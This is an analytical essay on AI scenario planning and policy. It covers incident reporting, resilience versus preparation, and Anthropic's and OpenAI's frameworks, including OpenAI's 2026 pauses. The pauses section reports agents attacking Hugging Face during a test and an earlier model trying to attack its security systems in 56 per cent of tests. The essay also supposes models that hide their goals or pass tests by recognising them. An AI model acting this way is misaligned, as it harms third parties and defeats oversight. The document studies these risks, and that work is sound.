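| Slow Burn | Warn users about agents that delete files or obey attackers | Compliance costs hit small firms during a market slump |
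| Open Frontier | Show which attacks are getting past defences | Developers of open-weight models may never learn how people use them |
| Augmented Growth | Help allies check that shared safety standards work | Governments may conceal incidents |
| Transformation Economy | Find faults in systems that much of the economy relies on | Most developers are abroad, and job losses are not incidents |
| Take-Off | Reveal a common cause behind faults that look isolated | Reports may come too late, and a misaligned AI may help write them |

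The basic duty to report has some value in all five scenarios. It could be most valuable in Take-Off, because a regulator that received reports from many companies might see a pattern that each company misses. But the regulator would need skilled investigators and the power to demand records, or the reports would go unread.

Placing the duty only on developers works much less well in Open Frontier, where many organisations run downloaded models themselves. Extending it to large users of AI would help there, but would add more paperwork in the other scenarios.

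Some versions of the policy could do harm. In Slow Burn, where defences generally keep up with attacks, immediate publication would help other companies fix a fault. In Open Frontier, attackers are usually ahead and could exploit the fault before anyone repaired it. A better version would keep reports confidential to the regulator until the fault is repaired, and then publish them. In Take-Off, a low number of reports could falsely reassure ministers because the AI conceals its goals. Companies in any scenario might also look less hard for incidents they would have to report, so the law should punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

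Existing law already has some of these weaknesses. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines the case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose. It gives two further examples of the risk of underreporting: a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

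Reporting is also politically easier than most AI policy, because people who disagree about superintelligence can support it for different reasons. But broad agreement doesn't guarantee action. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that both camps favour transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the US federal government had taken no concrete action on them.

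### Which futures deserve the most preparation?

Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on plausible, consequential and demanding scenarios, especially those nobody has prepared for. They think governments should plan for a rapid arrival of AGI even if they consider it unlikely, just as they should for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Their best argument is that experts may keep disagreeing until events show who was right, when it will be too late to prepare. Much of the preparation would also be useful if AGI came late. For example, a government that builds an AI testing laboratory in the 2020s will still have a use for it if transformative AI arrives in 2050.

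Sarma and colleagues also take the opposing argument seriously. Money spent on unlikely futures is unavailable for present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors or hinder defensive uses of AI. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile when compared with a possible catastrophe. They therefore favour investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly argues that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

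For policies that do depend on timing, Sarma and colleagues choose the trigger according to the danger. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release. Help for workers can wait until job losses are visible, provided that governments have already arranged the money and the administration. AI completing multiweek software projects would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far off.

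The researchers, who had language models draft most of the report and then checked and revised it, also warn against automatic "trip wires". They argue that thresholds are better for guiding assessment than for committing anyone to a response, because AI has passed professional exams and outgrown many tests without causing a dramatic change in policy. But the same history also supports committing to responses in advance, since governments may have done little because they had made no commitments. A sensible compromise would be to commit to a review with a deadline and a named decision-maker, while leaving the response open.

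The main difficulty with this approach is that takeoff may be fast. In *AI 2027*, an AI that surpasses every human at AI research arrives only six months after one that codes better than any human. A government that waited until AI could complete multiweek projects before starting an 18-month programme would finish a year too late. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right, and they advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

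Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies based on speculative risks. They think estimates of AI catastrophe lack a sound basis, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also doubt the idea behind capability triggers. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* claims that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, according to the summary on the *At a glance* page of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

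Their best argument is that if safety depends on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, one theft or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, makes a biological attack harder whether the attacker used a secret model, a public one or a textbook. Even people who reject their view of AI can accept much of this. *AI is not normal technology* calls that view deeply wrong but says the policy conclusions may be correct, because defences must keep pace with attackers.

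Resilience helps much less against a disaster that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some measures, such as promoting open model releases, that they say could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain little time because rivals can match the leading models within months. That is a good reply if progress is steady, but in a four-month takeoff, a delay of a few months could decide the outcome. Their advice therefore depends on judging such a takeoff unlikely, though they decline to estimate its probability.

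They also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act. A plan that would work in every scenario may be worse than a cruder one that people will actually carry out.

Other people concentrate on the futures where their own actions would make the most difference. They give little weight to futures that will go well without them or badly whatever anyone does. This makes sense for a small organisation with one kind of expertise, because working on an outcome it can't affect is a poor use of its time, even if that outcome is terrible and likely.

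In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning to governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. They argue that a measure can be justified even if it has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, because the transition to transformative AI may matter so much. They accept that most of the work would be redundant if AI progress plateaued. Their strongest point is that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably miss its best opportunity to act.

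In the payoff example, preparing now scores 60 points more than waiting in a takeoff and 5 more with steady progress, but 50 fewer in a plateau. Weighted by the probabilities above, the gains total 7 points and the loss 35. Preparing would be worthwhile only if it lost less than 10 points in a plateau. Winter and Bullock's argument depends on meeting such a test. They think their measures would, because the costs fall mainly on taxpayers and hardly affect innovation. But "almost unlimited" spending is a large cost, and a later government could abuse the new powers even if AI progress had stalled.

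It is also not always clear in which scenario one's own work matters most. A researcher might focus on an early takeoff because few others are ready for one, or on a late one because there would be time to finish the work. Both choices follow from the same principle, and people can easily persuade themselves that their help is most needed in the scenario they already have a plan for.

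## Have scenarios changed what laboratories and governments do?

Testing a plan against scenarios helps only if someone then changes the plan, and there is little published evidence that this has happened in AI. Companies have used scenarios to explain their strategies, and at least one British government department has built an exercise around them. None of the cases below shows that a published scenario changed a decision. The closest case is a slowdown at OpenAI in August 2026, which followed a plan the company had written in advance, but that plan was based on capability thresholds rather than a set of scenarios.

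Uses of a scenario can be graded by the strength of the evidence:

- Cited: someone refers to the scenario or mentions having read it.
- Used in an exercise: people work through it to examine their plans.
- Changed a decision: records show what an organisation intended, what it did instead, and that the scenario was a reason.

Few organisations keep records good enough to meet the third grade. Shell's head of planning attributed the company's investments in coal and nuclear power to early scenario work, and that account comes closer to the third grade than anything published about AI.

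### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

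Anthropic would help society adapt in the first case, develop and spread safe training methods in the second, and gather evidence that safety methods fail and raise the alarm in the third. It gives no probabilities for the cases. Its research covers all three but focuses on the second, intermediate case, where it expects research to make the most difference.

Preparing for several scenarios at once works well for choosing research projects, because many projects are useful in more than one scenario. A method for detecting deception could help show that a system is safe in the optimistic case, or that it is dangerous in the pessimistic one. But a company can't do the same when it decides whether to build the most advanced models. Anthropic argues that it needs such models because some dangers appear only in them, but if the pessimistic case is true, building them brings the disaster closer.

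Anthropic also concedes that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. The company could therefore get years of reassuring results before learning that it should have stopped. It responds by assuming that it may be in the pessimistic case until it has sufficient evidence otherwise, but it doesn't specify what would be sufficient.

The post uses the three cases to explain Anthropic's strategy, but doesn't show that they changed it. The clearest decision it describes is to keep the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic made that choice before it published the cases, and links it to a wish not to speed up AI progress.

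### OpenAI's case for a slow takeoff

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argues that a slower takeoff is "easier to make safe" and that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives society time to adapt. He also sorts futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He writes that many people at OpenAI think the safest combination is AGI soon with a slow takeoff.

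Part of the reason is "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use once they found the right method. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If someone discovers how to build AGI in 2033 instead of 2028, there will be 32 times as many chips to run it on, so its effects could be much more sudden.

This argument gives a company a safety reason to hurry, but hurrying also leaves less time to prepare before takeoff. Suppose a slow takeoff lasts five years and a fast one six months, and that the chance of a slow one is 70 per cent if AGI comes in 2028 and 40 per cent if it comes in 2033. The expected length of takeoff is then 3.65 years for 2028 and 2.3 years for 2033. Hurrying adds 1.35 years during takeoff but removes five years before it, so it improves safety only if a year during takeoff is worth at least 3.7 years beforehand.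 The argument therefore depends on a claim of this kind, which could be true because researchers would have the real systems to study during takeoff.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy suspected that Altman was rationalising what he already wanted to do, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had intensified competition. If it did, OpenAI had shortened the time to AGI while weakening the coordination that was supposed to make an early AGI safer.

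### If progress is continuous

By early 2025 OpenAI had rejected its earlier view that AGI would arrive in a single discontinuous moment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* treats the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, a company learns to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the related assumption that a modest increase in computing power and research effort will not produce a large jump in general capability. This would let the company find flaws in its safety methods by testing them on successive models. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if computing power and research effort grew quickly.

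MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, asks in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) what OpenAI means by "continuous". The answer matters because even without a sudden jump, capability can grow faster than a company can learn from experience. In the simple feedback model with r at 2, successive doublings of AI software might take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. A company that needs three months of public use to find and fix a fault would fall behind after the third doubling.

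Safeguards can also fail suddenly even when capabilities improve smoothly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns that precautions may stop working between one model and the next. For example, a model just good enough to recognise when someone is testing it might pass every test its predecessors failed.

It is hard to trace a laboratory's decision to an assumption about takeoff, as OpenAI's account of GPT-2 shows. The company wrote that it had held back the language model because it was treating progress as discontinuous. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, accused it of rewriting history. As Fortune (2025) recounts, OpenAI released a partial version of GPT-2 and then the full model months later, which looks a lot like the gradual deployment it now recommends. The decision fits both a discontinuous and a gradual view of progress, so it is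 poor evidence that either view produced it.

OpenAI's leaders have since described progress in more dramatic terms. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", and Fortune (2025) reported that some people dismissed this as hype. In September 2026 the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalled in *An Alien Mind* that research results in mid-2023 had convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He also writes that he strongly expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

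Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes the scientist as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies agree on shared safety standards. In a 2023 post, Altman had also called for AI developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

### Did OpenAI plan its pauses?

OpenAI first published a plan for dangerous capabilities in December 2023. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards even during development if a model reaches a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

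In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Weeks later, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the attack, might be at the Critical threshold. The table lists what OpenAI did.

| When in 2026 | Action | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | Stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
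| In the following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The incident, though OpenAI also cites Astra |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The framework, with new security rules |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New requirements |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The framework |

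OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ in emphasis. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons. *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the attack and says the company used it to strengthen its training systems. Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the attack. The pause was probably mostly a response to an emergency.

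The slowdown of 7 August followed the written plan more closely. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and that it acted without waiting for proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown, and suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

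But the plan left much of the response open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond at the Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Nobody can know whether it would have been as careful with Astra if the Hugging Face attack had not just happened. The framework probably influenced the decision, but OpenAI's statements about the pauses don't mention any published scenario.

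The attack also exposed a gap in learning from deployment. After testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It had concentrated its monitoring on the research runs it considered most dangerous, so some runs lacked equivalent protection. A stress test against a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which the danger develops inside the company, would have given OpenAI a reason to check the other runs. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

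Companies write these plans themselves and can change them. Axios notes that Anthropic previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models under certain conditions. Anthropic announced in a 2023 post that it would make such commitments, but it did not derive them from the three cases in that post.

### What governments have done with them

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its scenarios to test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. In the one case it describes in some detail, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to look for weak points in its current strategies and for actions that would help in several futures.

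The department assumed highly capable AI because it wanted to know how the health system would use and govern it. It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and then compared their effects on patients, staff, care services and inequality. Clinicians, regulators, academics and others commented on the scenarios in interviews, and the department revised the scenarios based on its analysis of the interviews.

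The department clearly used the scenarios in an exercise, and fairly thoroughly. But the case study lists no policy that the department adopted, dropped or changed as a result. It also isn't an independent evaluation, because two of the department's staff supplied the account and the office that wrote the scenarios published it.

The choice of scenarios also limited what the exercise could find. The department left out Slow Burn, which would have been an obvious way to ask whether hospitals might sign expensive contracts for AI that disappoints. It left out Open Frontier too, the scenario in which capable models are most widely available and attackers usually have the advantage, which matters to anyone holding medical records.

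Sarma and colleagues suggest that exercises may not lead to decisions partly because planning based on forecasts rarely develops through occasional projects, and senior officials usually have to direct it.

International use of scenarios is harder to trace to a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes futures where AI progress plateaus, slows, continues steadily or accelerates, much like the OECD's four. The report gives officials in many countries the same set of possibilities, but this counts only as citation unless one of their governments can point to something it did differently as a result.

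The best-known reader of *AI 2027* in government is the US vice president, JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That is one of the story's central problems, but the interview doesn't show that the story gave him this concern, which was already common in Washington, or affected any policy.

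### How a scenario can change the future

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can influence the events they describe. A prediction that AGI will come soon may attract money and talent, which could make it arrive sooner, while a prediction that it is far off may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, is an example of a forecast that influenced what it predicted. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research to keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This was useful because it helped suppliers and manufacturers coordinate. Shared expectations about AI could likewise help governments and safety researchers prepare at the same time, but they could also help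 companies race.

An invented example shows how one story can push companies towards either caution or racing. Two companies each choose between the two. A cautious company scores 10 if its rival is also cautious and 0 if the rival races. A racing company scores 6 either way. Caution therefore has the higher expected score if the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to be cautious.

A company that sees a 70 per cent chance that its rival will be cautious will be cautious too. If a convincing story in which everyone races lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, the company will race. Its rival will then have good reason to race as well, and the story will seem to have predicted this. But the story might also convince the company that racing is more dangerous than it had thought. If racing is worth only 3, caution is still better at 50 per cent, because caution scores 5 on average. The story's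 effect depends on whether readers learn more from it about their rivals' intentions or about the danger of winning.

Critics of *AI 2027* worry about the first effect. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued soon after its publication that it made frightening outcomes seem inevitable and hid the points at which people could still change course. She thought this made those outcomes more likely, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they did not want them. They had invited readers to debate and counter the scenario, and planned prizes for the best alternatives. They later published *AI 2040*, which describes what they want governments to do.

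That answers part of the objection. A story with two endings and an invitation to write others does not present the future as fixed. But even in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the American government concentrates computing power in one company while China is close behind. An official could easily conclude that the United States has to win first and be careful later. The team recommended an international agreement 15 months later, but that recommendation probably reached only some of the original's readers.

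### Judging a warning afterwards

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the prediction may have been wrong or people may have acted on it. Suppose an observer thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or exaggerated. If nobody acts, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent if the warning is sound and 5 per cent if it is exaggerated. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the observer should lower the probability that the warning was sound from 50 to about 30 per cent, because 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95) is about 0.3.

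Now suppose governments act and cut the risk by four-fifths, to 12 per cent if the warning was sound and 1 per cent if it was not. After the same safe outcome, the probability that the warning was sound falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent, or 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.99), so the observer learns almost nothing from the absence of a disaster. Authors can exploit this by taking credit whenever no disaster occurs, and critics can dismiss every successful warning as a false alarm.

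A prediction can also come true partly because people believed it. For example, investors who read that AI will automate AI research by 2027 may fund companies to try.

Authors can make their scenarios easier to judge by stating what they expect with and without government action. They can also separate outcomes that publication could easily affect, such as whether two countries sign a treaty, from those it would hardly affect, such as how well existing models do on a particular test. To know whether a warning helped, readers will still need evidence that somebody acted on it.

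### Who writes the scenarios?

People who work at AI companies have a stake in what others believe about AI. A prediction of rapid progress can help a company raise money, and a warning of danger can support rules that burden its competitors. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 post that its work on AI might have biased its view of how fast AI would advance.

Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* draws on that experience. He therefore knows more about how such a company operates, but leaving a company does not remove every connection to it. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

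Funding can affect the measurements too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. The researchers want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

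Their own report shows how difficult full independence has become. RAND paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, publishes a list of donors, and says the donors have no influence over its findings. The researchers thank both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, which is a good sign because the two disagree about nearly every important question in the subject. But language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and a reader can't tell whether this slanted it towards those companies' views of the future.

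An author's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, not to reject it. Claims that go against the author's interest deserve more trust, and OpenAI's pauses did cost it money. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably used computing power worth $4 million to $15 million, though that is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

Claims that help a company release a product need more checking. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding security systems when given extremely hard tasks. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, had tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and used it to support its own decision. An outside evaluator could repeat the test with tasks the company had never seen.
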